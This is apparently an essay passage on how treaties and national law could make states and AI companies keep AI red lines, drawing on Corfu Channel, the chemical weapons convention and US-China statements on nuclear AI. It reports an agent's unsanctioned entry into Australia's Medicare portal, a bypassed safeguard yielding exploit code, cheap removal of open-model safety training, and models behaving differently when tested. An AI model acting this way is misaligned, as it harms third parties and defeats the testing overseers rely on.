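If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, companies would have to carry out most of the agreement. But treaties bind states, and a company usually has no duties under one until its own government turns it into national law. OpenAI or DeepSeek could therefore lawfully ignore a ban that their governments had signed but not yet enacted. The effect of an AI prohibition would depend on how far a government is responsible for companies it does not own, and on whether it can make them obey.

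### When a private act counts as the state's

Lawyers usually start from the articles on state responsibility drafted by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. Courts often treat the articles as a statement of existing law, although they are not a treaty. A state is responsible for the acts of its officials, soldiers and agencies, even when they exceed their authority or ignore instructions. It is not normally responsible for the acts of private people or companies.

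Article 8 makes an exception for people who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, has read "control" narrowly. In the 1980s the United States paid and armed the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. The ICJ ruled in 1986 that the United States was responsible for its own support but not for everything the contras did, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they broke the law. A UN war crimes tribunal later found this test too strict and required only "overall control" of an armed group. The Commission pointed out that the tribunal was deciding a different question, whether a war counted as international.

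Under the ICJ's test, a state would not be responsible for a company's actions just because the company depended on government contracts. If an intelligence agency told a developer to attack another country's power grid, the state would be responsible for the attack, but the victim would have trouble proving that the agency gave the instruction.

Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for private conduct if it later acknowledges that conduct and adopts it as its own. Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The ICJ treated the occupation that followed, but not the seizure itself, as Iran's act because Ayatollah Khomeini had approved the occupation and decided to continue it. A government could become responsible in the same way if it praised a company for breaking into a rival's network and kept the stolen files.

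These rules are looser for a country whose AI companies are private. A state is responsible for hackers in an army unit who exceed their orders, but probably not for engineers at a private company who do the same.

### The duty to prevent harm

A state can still break the law by failing to stop a private act. This duty, called due diligence, owes much to the Corfu Channel case. On 22 October 1946, two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed through Albanian waters in a channel that the Royal Navy had swept for mines and thought safe. The destroyer Saumarez struck a mine, and the Volage struck another while towing her. *Summary of Relevant Aspects of Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (IILJ, New York University, 2016) gives the death toll as 45, though Britain's own claim gave 44. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found a newly laid minefield in the channel.

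Britain suspected that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's agreement, but the International Court of Justice found no proof of that. Its *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949) still held Albania responsible, by 11 votes to 5, because Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. The court inferred this knowledge from indirect evidence. Albania kept a close watch on the strait and had fired towards British cruisers that May. Laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, and the nearest mine was 500 metres from shore. Experts sent by the court could see a small, blacked-out boat from a lookout post on a moonless night. Albanian lookouts had reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion.

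The judges refused to assume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory. But they let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, because a victim cannot investigate inside another country. They also held that a state may have to explain what happened and cannot simply plead ignorance.

A victim of an AI system would find it much harder to prove that a government knew what the system was doing. OpenAI took weeks to discover that its agent had entered the Medicare portal, so Australia could hardly have shown that the US government knew. Laws that make companies report incidents would help, because a government that had received a report could no longer claim ignorance, though a government might prefer not to receive reports for the same reason.

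The ICJ's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change puts less weight on knowledge of a particular act. Foster (2025) writes in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* that the duty to regulate private actors appears throughout the opinion. A state may be responsible if it fails to pass the laws needed to limit emissions from companies under its jurisdiction, and it must do more as the harm becomes more probable and more serious. If judges reasoned about AI in the same way, a government with no law on frontier developers might be at fault even if it did not know about the system that caused the harm. But the opinion is not binding, it concerns environmental harm, and no international court has extended it to AI.

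The duty is also hard to enforce against the countries that matter most. Neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction. Even Albania, which agreed to let the court decide the Corfu case, did not pay Britain until the 1990s.

Under the Commission's Article 14, a state breaks a duty to prevent an event when the event happens, which would be too late for an AI system that nobody can recall. Drafters could avoid this problem by requiring the preparations themselves, so that a state without a licensing law or inspectors would be in breach before anything went wrong.

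### Making states answer for private spacecraft

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, reprinted in a collection by the United Nations (2002), goes further than due diligence. Under Article VI, states bear international responsibility for national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. The appropriate state must authorise private activities and provide "continuing supervision". Article VII makes a state liable for damage an object causes if the state launches it, arranges the launch or provides the territory for it. The arrangement was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which had wanted only governments to operate in space, and the United States, which wanted to leave room for companies.

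A similar clause in an AI treaty would remove most of the difficulty of attribution. If a company's model shut down a hospital abroad, the victim would need to show only that a particular state was responsible for the company, not that the government controlled the company or knew about the attack.

The clause would not bind companies by itself, though. Montgomery (2018) argues in *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity* that American regulators cannot lawfully block a private mission on the basis of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty alone. If she is right, a new kind of business can go unregulated until Congress passes a law that covers it.

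Companies can also avoid a country's rules by operating abroad. The US Federal Communications Commission refused to license four satellites built by Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, because they might be too small to track. Swarm launched them anyway in January 2018, on an Indian rocket. It later agreed to pay $900,000, but the satellites were already in orbit. An AI company could similarly rent computing power in a country with looser rules, without a publicly visible event like a launch.

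### How the chemical convention reaches private plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for inspecting private companies to enforce a ban. Each member state must make it a crime for anyone on its territory to produce or keep chemical weapons, and extend that law to its citizens abroad. Each state also needs a national office to collect information from companies and pass it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors to check it.

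A company's duties depend on what it makes. The strictest rules cover nerve agents and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use. Looser rules cover chemicals that industry needs in bulk, such as phosgene, which armies used in the First World War and manufacturers now use to make plastics. Some plants that make none of the listed chemicals must still declare themselves, because they might be able to switch to making weapons. This applies to plants that made more than 200 tonnes of other organic chemicals in the previous year, or more than 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

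A plant that exceeds either figure faces only paperwork and perhaps a visit, so governments have little reason to fight over the exact number.

Governments must submit declarations every year, and OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) covers the latest round. The OPCW planned 241 industrial inspections a year before the pandemic and 200 a year for 2024 and 2025. Britain's national office collects information from about 350 organisations annually, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Companies, universities and individuals must answer the office's questions and admit OPCW inspectors, and anyone who wants to make, hold or use the most toxic chemicals needs a licence.

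American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 193 members owned more than 90 per cent of the country's capacity for basic chemicals, had backed a convention for over a decade, according to *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, a ratification campaign document on the Federation of American Scientists website. Another campaign document there, *Industry, business support CWC*, says industry helped write the rules on inspections and trade secrets and tested them in seven full trial inspections. Governments ran trials too. A United Nations record of the negotiations lists an Australian paper of February 1992 on a trial inspection, and another on a survey of Australia's chemical industry.

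Campaign documents show this support at its strongest, but the companies had good commercial reasons for it. The convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined. FAS's *Business backs the CWC* records a letter in which the association's president, Fred Webber, warned that the United States stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales. The companies did not make chemical weapons, so they lost no business from the ban itself. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, according to Process Engineering's *Chemical weapons ban in force*.

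Congress then took until October 1998 to pass the law that bound American companies, and inspectors did not reach their plants until 2000. The law allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. Other governments could cite both exceptions to justify limiting inspections themselves. An AI treaty could be delayed and weakened just as much when countries turn it into national law.

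Industry support also had limits. ICCA, the chemical industry's international association, has objected to some of the OPCW's work on safety and security, saying it could imply that the industry is fundamentally unsafe and that national rules are inadequate.

AI companies might follow a similar pattern. Few customers pay for help with biological weapons or attacks on power grids, so companies would lose little from bans on these. The threat of exclusion from foreign markets would also give them a reason to cooperate. The chemical equivalent of the fifth test line would be a cap on how many tonnes of ordinary chemicals a company may sell, which the industry would surely have fought.

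### Resolution 1540 and the Khan network

Declarations work for companies that keep records and want to stay in business, but they do much less to stop people who intend to break the law. In March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect that had built its own plant for the nerve agent sarin, released it on the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, notes that weapons in private hands were not on the international agenda until after the attacks of September 2001, even though Aum had already shown the danger.

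The next shock was that A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of private firms and middlemen. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, many of them made in a Malaysian factory. Khan confessed on television the following February, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

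Pakistan maintained that Khan had acted on his own. Under the Commission's articles, that would not necessarily clear the state, because a state can be responsible for what an official does in his official capacity even if he exceeds his authority, and Khan had run a government laboratory. No government took the matter to court.

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004. Fourth Freedom Forum's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation and the United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* names both the 2001 attacks and the Khan revelations as motives. The revelations probably made governments act faster on an idea they already had. President George W. Bush had proposed such a resolution to the General Assembly in September 2003, before the ship was diverted. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* dates the American draft to that December.

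The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* forbids states to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass laws against anyone who tries to make, acquire or transfer such weapons, and must control related materials with guards, record-keeping, border checks and export rules. The definition of a non-state actor covers anyone acting without a state's lawful authority, so it would include a rogue supplier as well as a terrorist. According to a briefing by Chatham House, a British think tank, the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which let it bind every member state without waiting for each to ratify.

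The five permanent members of the Security Council negotiated Resolution 1540 among themselves for months before the ten elected members saw it. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) describes how the text became a narrower code of conduct that the five could accept, with no definition of "terrorist". The resolution calls for "appropriate" and "effective" measures about a dozen times each without setting a standard for either. It created a committee to read states' reports but gave it no inspectors. The Council set up the committee for at most two years and has since extended it to 2032, but nobody knows how many sales the arrangement has prevented.

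The OPCW (2026) treats full enforcement of the Chemical Weapons Convention as itself a contribution to fighting terrorism. The same reasoning would apply to AI, because a thief or terrorist is less likely to get a dangerous model from a developer whose government already inspects it.

A resolution of this kind could also bind countries that host data centres but have no frontier developer. The United States and China would both have to accept it, since each has a veto. Some of the law needed for the third test line, on weapons, may already exist. The "related materials" in Resolution 1540 include technology on national control lists that someone could use to design these weapons. If a government listed an AI model because it could help build a biological weapon, the resolution's duty to secure and control such technology would arguably cover the model. States have not agreed to read the resolution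 this way, and the duty would have little effect once anyone could download the model.

### Who would have to comply

An AI agreement would have to reach four kinds of private actor. The numbers in the table are rough guesses.

| Actor | How many | What governments can use | Main way to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | About a dozen, nearly all American or Chinese | Licences, audits, export controls | Secret internal work |
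| Makers of openly released models | Dozens, many of them Chinese | National law before release | None needed, since nobody can recall a released model |
| Firms renting compute abroad | Hundreds or more | Customer checks by cloud companies | Shell companies and lax host countries |
| Criminal groups | Unknown | Police and intelligence | Downloaded or stolen models |

There are far fewer frontier developers than chemical companies affected by the convention, which numbered about 2,000 in the United States, so developers should be much easier to supervise. But a small number helps less if a single breach is enough to defeat the rule. If each company has an independent 2 per cent chance of breaking a rule in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 18 per cent for ten companies and 87 per cent for a hundred, by the formula used earlier for inspectors' reruns. The chemical convention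 can survive a few violations because a company that breaks the rules makes one stock of gas, which inspectors can find and destroy. A ban on releasing a particular AI capability may fail after one violation, because a developer that publishes a forbidden model gives it to everyone.

### The legal levers in late 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers over general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, and order its maker to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, or $600 million for one with sales of $20 billion. But the EU's AI Act exempts military and national security uses, so it does not cover the first test line. A developer could also keep its best models out of Europe.

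In the United States, most of the law on frontier developers comes from individual states, including California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish a safety plan and report critical safety incidents, and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with registration required from November 2026. Both laws mainly require plans and reports.

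These laws also give foreign governments little to rely on. An American state cannot conclude a treaty, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a dedicated board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, NDTV Profit reported that month, but nobody can enforce it in court.

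Washington had taken much stronger action in June. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both under export controls, according to TechCentral, a South African technology site. Researchers at Amazon had got round one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said they had simply asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had identified the weaknesses and in one case written code to exploit them. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, arguing that weaker rival models could do the same, but it disabled both models worldwide overnight. It restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it described as having no rules, protocol or playbook.

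The episode is the best evidence that a government can control a closed model. One official's order took two of the world's most capable models out of use within hours. The episode is less encouraging as a precedent for an agreement between states, because Washington acted alone and used rules written for physical goods. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, called the order "a standing policy tool" that officials could turn on any company that became inconvenient.

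In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more predictable arrangement. Developers would fund a standards body overseen by the US government and at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Later, models would have to pass the tests before developers could offer them in the US. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan, perhaps for the same reason that chemical companies once helped write inspection rules. But Hassabis did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, objected that comparable bodies in banking worked because members faced real penalties for breaking the rules.

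Countries without a frontier developer have little power over the companies that build frontier models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules in 19 such countries and the EU. Only 22 per cent of the provisions it found were in binding law, and none outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions on what people do with AI outnumbered prohibitions on what a system can do by nearly four to one, so authorities can mostly act only after someone misuses a system. The paper argues that these countries can close gaps in their own rules without waiting for a treaty on forbidden capabilities. Most limits on training and release would still have to come from an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

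### How company promises have lasted

Companies have set their own limits while waiting for governments to act. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Companies from the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, thus accepted something close to a red line. But each company chose its own thresholds and could revise them, and several missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing them.

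Anthropic had gone further in 2023, when it pledged to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Although it was the company most willing to restrict itself, it dropped the pledge in February 2026 because it expected others to keep training. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic faced the same choice as the rival states in the earlier example, where a state that held back alone did worse than one that joined the race. Its retreat is strong evidence that a limit on one company's main product will not last while competitors are free to ignore it. It is weaker evidence against a treaty limit that binds all of them, though a company could still suspect its rivals of cheating.

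The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that more than 1,200 people at frontier companies signed a 2026 statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They did not ask for a pause, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist.

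The letter's signatories disagree about what should follow. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would prefer companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis. The letter is good evidence that many insiders would welcome the ability to slow down together, but not that they would accept the same limit. Their signatures also do not commit their employers.

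### Few firms at the frontier, and models anyone can download

Those who think states could control AI companies point out that few companies can train the most capable models. These companies need vast data centres and a steady supply of chips, which governments can cut off. If a model stays on its developer's servers, the government that regulates the developer can have the model tested, restricted or switched off, as the US government showed in June. China also has strong powers over its companies, which must register public chatbots with the internet regulator. Together, the American and Chinese governments could regulate nearly every frontier developer.

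The weakness in this argument is that most dangers arise at a fixed level of ability, which more companies can reach as the technology improves. The number of companies able to train the best model may remain small for years, but the number able to train a model that can help make a virus will grow. At the rates used earlier for compute caps (a threefold yearly gain from algorithms and 1.3-fold from hardware), an ability that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $6.6 million in two years and about $430,000 in four. A permit system for the largest training runs could keep working with a dozen companies, but the lines on weapons, self-copying and attacks on infrastructure would have to cover a growing number.

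Open release shortens the delay because other people need no training budget. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, published his company's latest model openly and argues that security comes from broad access, not technological barriers. Outsiders can examine an open model for flaws, and its users do not depend on a foreign company. But removing its safeguards is cheap. In 2023 researchers stripped the safety training from one of Meta's open Llama 2 models for less than $200. A rule that a model must refuse to help with weapons does not constrain anyone who has removed its safeguards.

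The June shutdown probably made open models more attractive. Countries that had built services on Anthropic's models learned that the US government could cut off their access overnight. Each time a government uses its control over a few companies, other countries have more reason to choose models it cannot control.

An agreement could forbid developers to openly release any model that fails a test for a dangerous ability. Breaches would be much easier to detect than breaches of most AI prohibitions, because the release would be public and rival states would know of it within hours. They could punish the developer's government, but they could not undo the release. The rule would also not prevent theft, so developers would need security good enough to keep out foreign spies.

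If open models keep trailing the best closed ones, controls on frontier developers would still delay a dangerous ability. The value of that delay depends on how quickly people can prepare. Software companies with early access to a model that finds flaws could repair many of them in a few months. Health services would need much longer to prepare for an engineered virus. The delay hardly matters for nuclear launch decisions, because a government chooses what to connect to its own missiles, whichever models are available.

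## Lines on what AI systems do and lines on what states do

When a government connects an AI system to its missiles, it makes a choice that another government can try to change with a threat or an offer. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have chosen to break into Australia's Medicare portal, so a rule against such break-ins has to work differently.

Conduct lines limit what a state decides or does, and behaviour lines limit what an AI system does. For example, the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight other members of a Forum council on AI, says that an AI agent must not spy on people through webcams, even if this would help with a legitimate request.

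A capability line prohibits systems that can do a specified thing, even if they never do it, and testers check for the ability before release. States took a similar step with chemical weapons when they extended the ban on using gas to cover possessing it.

The table sorts the five test lines by the kind that fits each best. Only the first is fairly pure.

| Test line | Main kind | Where another kind comes in |
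|---|---|---|
| AI decision to use nuclear weapons | Conduct | Behaviour, if a system launches without having been given authority |
| Self-copying outside human control | Behaviour | Capability, if states ban models that pass replication tests |
| Help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Capability | Behaviour, when a model answers a user; conduct, when a state uses AI in its own weapons programme |
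| Autonomous attack on infrastructure | Behaviour | Conduct, when a state gives a system authority to attack |
| Training or self-improvement beyond a limit | Conduct, by a state that trains or permits it | Capability, if the limit is a test score; behaviour, if a system improves itself unasked |

A line that mixes behaviour and capability can leave governments arguing about which version they accepted. If a model refuses every request for help with a virus but would give good advice once someone removed its safeguards, it complies with a line on behaviour but breaches one on capability. Russell and his colleagues acknowledge that advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intentions and existing knowledge.

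They also want lines on AI behaviour to be fairly hard to comply with, so that developers have to improve their safety engineering instead of adding a simple output filter. That may be good policy inside one country, but it makes a line between rivals less likely to last, since the older lines that lasted mostly required little sacrifice.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the clearest conduct line for AI so far when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The English account from China's foreign ministry, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), uses the same words but says the presidents "stressed" the need. Biden's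 national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*).

The American account adds that both leaders stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese account leaves this out, so both governments have publicly backed only the nuclear sentence.

Neither government called that sentence a red line. In the Chinese account, Xi used the term for four other subjects (Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and its right to development) and said that no one must challenge them. The nuclear sentence came with no such warning. It is a declaratory line, and a weak one, because the two leaders affirmed a need without quite promising to meet it.

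The Lima sentence is also narrower than earlier pledges, which *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) traces back to 2022. That year Britain, France and the United States committed to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" could cover an AI system used to tell a president whether the objects on a radar screen are missiles, while the Lima sentence covers only the president's decision.

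Washington put the 2022 wording into a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023 and removed it before the launch that November, because talks with allies suggested the subject needed much more discussion. The wording returned in September 2024 in a blueprint from an international summit on military AI. More than 60 countries endorsed the blueprint, including four with nuclear weapons (the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan). China attended but did not endorse it, and two months later Xi accepted the narrower sentence in Lima. The blueprint covered many other subjects, so the word "informing" may not have been the reason China declined. But Lora Saalman of SIPRI, cited in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, says the United States and China both show signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

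In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a broader, non-binding resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It urged nuclear-armed states to keep these systems under human control. More than 110 states voted in favour, and fewer than ten, including the United States and Russia, voted against. The American vote is compatible with the Lima sentence, because a government can reserve the launch decision for a person while using AI in the systems that inform that person. The vote suggests that a line on the launch decision is about as much as the largest nuclear powers will accept for now.

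### The 2026 understanding on major military actions

Donald Trump's understanding with Xi in Shenzhen covers far more military activity, but its published basis is weaker. The source is an interview that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave to CNBC on 20 November 2026. The Straits Times quoted him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for superintelligence). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

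The first of these three rules covers every military decision, however small, while the others cover only major ones. The third covers only the launch of an operation, so a person could start one and let AI run it for weeks.

According to the Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's proposal. The article does not report that Trump accepted it, and does not mention military decisions.

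On the same day, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The leaders were willing to put that principle in writing, but they did not do the same for the understanding on military AI.

Trump's own position that day was unclear. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) says he rejected regulation, while Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said both leaders wanted it. He may have meant that he would accept rules agreed with China but not rules from a global body.

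| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Major military actions, or all military decisions |
| What people must do | Keep control | Be involved |
| American source | Written White House account | Bessent's interview |
| Chinese source | Written foreign ministry account, with the same wording | A general call for human control of AI |

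"Involved" is weaker than "control". An officer is involved if she approves each strike, if she watches a screen and can stop a strike, or if she only wrote the targeting rules a month earlier. "Major" could refer to the number of troops, the number of deaths or the political consequences. A cyberattack that shuts down a port might need no troops and kill nobody. A thousand drones might each carry out a minor strike, and the two governments could disagree about whether anything major had happened.

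Even so, a vague understanding may be useful. American and Chinese officials can each raise it if the other side's forces appear to delegate too much to AI. Bessent's remarks also publicly commit the Trump administration to a principle it did not have to announce. But a state could build almost any weapon and still claim to comply with the understanding.

### What human control would have to mean

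Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" from 2013. They meant it to exclude cases where a person only presses a button when a machine tells him to. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who takes part in a long-running unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese security experts, wants the two governments to agree on a definition. In a proposal described by The Straits Times in September 2026, he argued that without one they could use the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy.

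People can be involved in a decision without controlling it. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in the Gulf shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the soldiers operating it had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had no independent picture of the airspace and had been trained to trust the system, so its error effectively determined their decision.

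In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to assess the warning and enough freedom to contradict it. He reported a false alarm because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles and the ground radars showed nothing.

A definition could require each of these. Armed forces could also measure control in exercises by giving reviewers false recommendations. Suppose an AI system wrongly recommends an attack in 1 per cent of cases. If reviewers catch nine out of ten errors, the system will cause a wrongful attack in 0.1 per cent of cases. If they catch one in ten, the figure is 0.9 per cent and the reviewers have made almost no difference, but both arrangements satisfy Bessent's wording.

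Rivals would find it hard to agree on such a definition and harder to check it, because the measurements would come from secret exercises. A rule that gives a president at least six minutes to consider a nuclear launch would also reveal to an enemy how much warning time the president needs. A detailed definition is therefore more useful inside each country's own procedures, where a legislature or an inspector general could enforce it. Su and colleagues suggest that states should look beyond having a "human in the loop" and set red lines on which nuclear systems use AI and how extensively. A ban on any electronic path from an AI system to the launch controls would be easier to define than a state of mind, but outsiders would find it no easier to check.

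### Whether anyone receives the threat

The main objection to behaviour lines is that they cannot work as red lines. A red line works by changing somebody's decision, as Obama hoped to change Bashar al-Assad's decision about chemical weapons in Syria. But an AI system may cross a behaviour line without anyone deciding to cross it. In that case, a threat deters no one, because the officials who hear it never planned a breach and the system that commits the breach has nothing to fear from sanctions.

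The objection is right that nobody may have chosen the breach, but somebody decided to train the system, give it tools and run it where it could reach other people's networks. A threat can influence those decisions, and a line aimed at them would forbid training or deploying a system without good evidence that it will stay within bounds.

Nuclear safety rules work this way. Nobody at Chernobyl in April 1986 intended to destroy the reactor, and no foreign threat could have deterred the explosion. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which states adopted eight years later, covers decisions made before an accident can happen. Each member must forbid anyone to run a reactor without a licence, and must ensure that safety is assessed before a reactor is built and again before it starts up.

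Russell and his colleagues make the same distinction for AI. They expect governments to enforce limits on human uses mainly with penalties after a violation. For AI behaviours, they would add duties before release, including a safety case of the kind that nuclear and aviation regulators require. They would also build in safeguards, such as an automatic shutdown, in case the safety argument is wrong.

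A threat does less to encourage care than to prevent a deliberate act. Suppose precautions cost c and reduce the chance of a breach from r₀ to r₁. If other states trace a breach and respond with probability p, and their response costs L, a state that weighs only these factors takes the precautions when

p(r₀ − r₁)L > c

If precautions cut the risk of a breach from 10 per cent to 2 per cent and cost 1, and other states respond to half of all breaches, L must exceed 25. By the earlier inequality, a loss of just over 2 would deter a deliberate breach that gained the state 1 at the same odds of a response. The threat to a careless state has to be about 12 times larger because carelessness usually doesn't lead to a breach, and so goes unpunished.

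The state's own losses can make up much of the difference. If a breach would also cost the state H at home, the condition becomes

(r₀ − r₁)(pL + H) > c

If H is 10, a foreign response that imposes a loss of just over 5 would be enough. A government therefore needs much less outside pressure if it believes an escaped system would damage its own networks.

If states had a duty to license and inspect developers, punishment would depend less on luck, because other states could respond to a missing licence before any accident. The threat of punishment would then be directed at a particular government and could influence its decision whether to license and inspect.

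Evidence about an AI system is harder to judge than evidence about a reactor. Engineers can estimate how often pumps and valves fail, and only about 440 reactors are in operation. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident per year, the world could expect one about every 23 years. AI systems run as many copies and perform far more tasks. If a system passes n realistic tests without a breach, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its breach rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing with that confidence that it breaches a line less than once in a million tasks would take about three million clean tests. Even then, a company whose agents performed ten million tasks a day could face up to ten breaches a day on average. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, but models that recognise tests may behave differently.

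Russell and his colleagues regard formal proof as the gold standard for software, but nobody can yet produce such a proof for the general behaviour of a large model. A strict rule would therefore forbid most advanced systems, while a lenient one would allow some that later cross the line. Early nuclear reactor regulators faced a smaller version of this problem.

The reply also makes the line less salient. An attack on a hospital is a clear event, but it takes expert judgement to decide whether a system was "deployed without adequate evidence", and the developer's government would make that judgement first. Other states might see the attack and then receive a file showing that the paperwork was complete.

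Threats against a developer's government fail altogether once the system has escaped, because the developer may be unable to stop a copy running on rented machines in several countries. States would need a separate duty to help one another find and shut down such copies.

Another solution is to write a conduct line against the same danger. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposed that only humans should have authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. This turns much of the fourth test line into a rule about whom a state authorises. Generals can obey that rule, and a rival can threaten consequences if they break it. But it does not cover a commercial AI agent that enters a power company's network without being directed to, which is closer to what happened in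 2026.

### Duties of conduct and duties of result

Lawyers distinguish a duty of result, which requires a state to achieve a particular outcome, from a duty of conduct, which requires it to make a proper effort. A duty of conduct is easy to confuse with a conduct line. A state that promises not to let AI launch nuclear weapons has accepted a conduct line, but its legal duty is one of result, because it would break the promise if an AI launched a nuclear missile, however hard it had tried to prevent the launch.

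A duty of result fits that line because the state designs and owns its command system. It is less suited to lines on what AI systems do, because a government cannot guarantee the behaviour of every model in its territory. If any system's misbehaviour puts the government in breach, it may choose not to sign the agreement or not to look for violations.

International courts have read several duties to control others as duties of conduct. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that a state sponsoring a mining company in international waters must do its utmost to make the company comply but does not have to succeed in every case. It acknowledged that a victim may therefore get nothing if the state has met its duties and the company cannot pay.

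In 2007 the International Court of Justice applied the same idea to genocide. It found that Serbia had not carried out the genocide at Srebrenica but had broken its duty to prevent it. Serbia had influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and did not use it, and the finding did not require proof that Serbia had ordered the killings. The court awarded no compensation, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbian efforts would have stopped them.

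An AI treaty with only a duty of conduct would have the same weakness. A victim state would have to prove that the other state supervised its companies badly and, to be paid, that better supervision would have prevented the attack. A list of required steps would reduce the burden of proof, since a missing licence is easier to prove than a lack of effort. Drafters could also require compensation regardless of fault, as the Outer Space Treaty's liability clause partly does for damage by spacecraft, so that a government could pay for an accident without admitting to an attack. They could reserve sanctions for states that skipped the required steps.

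### How Australia treated the Medicare breach

Australia publicly treated the Medicare breach as a matter for OpenAI. Its politicians directed their criticism and questions at the company, which apologised. The Australian government may have raised the breach privately with the US government, but its public demands concerned what the company should have done.

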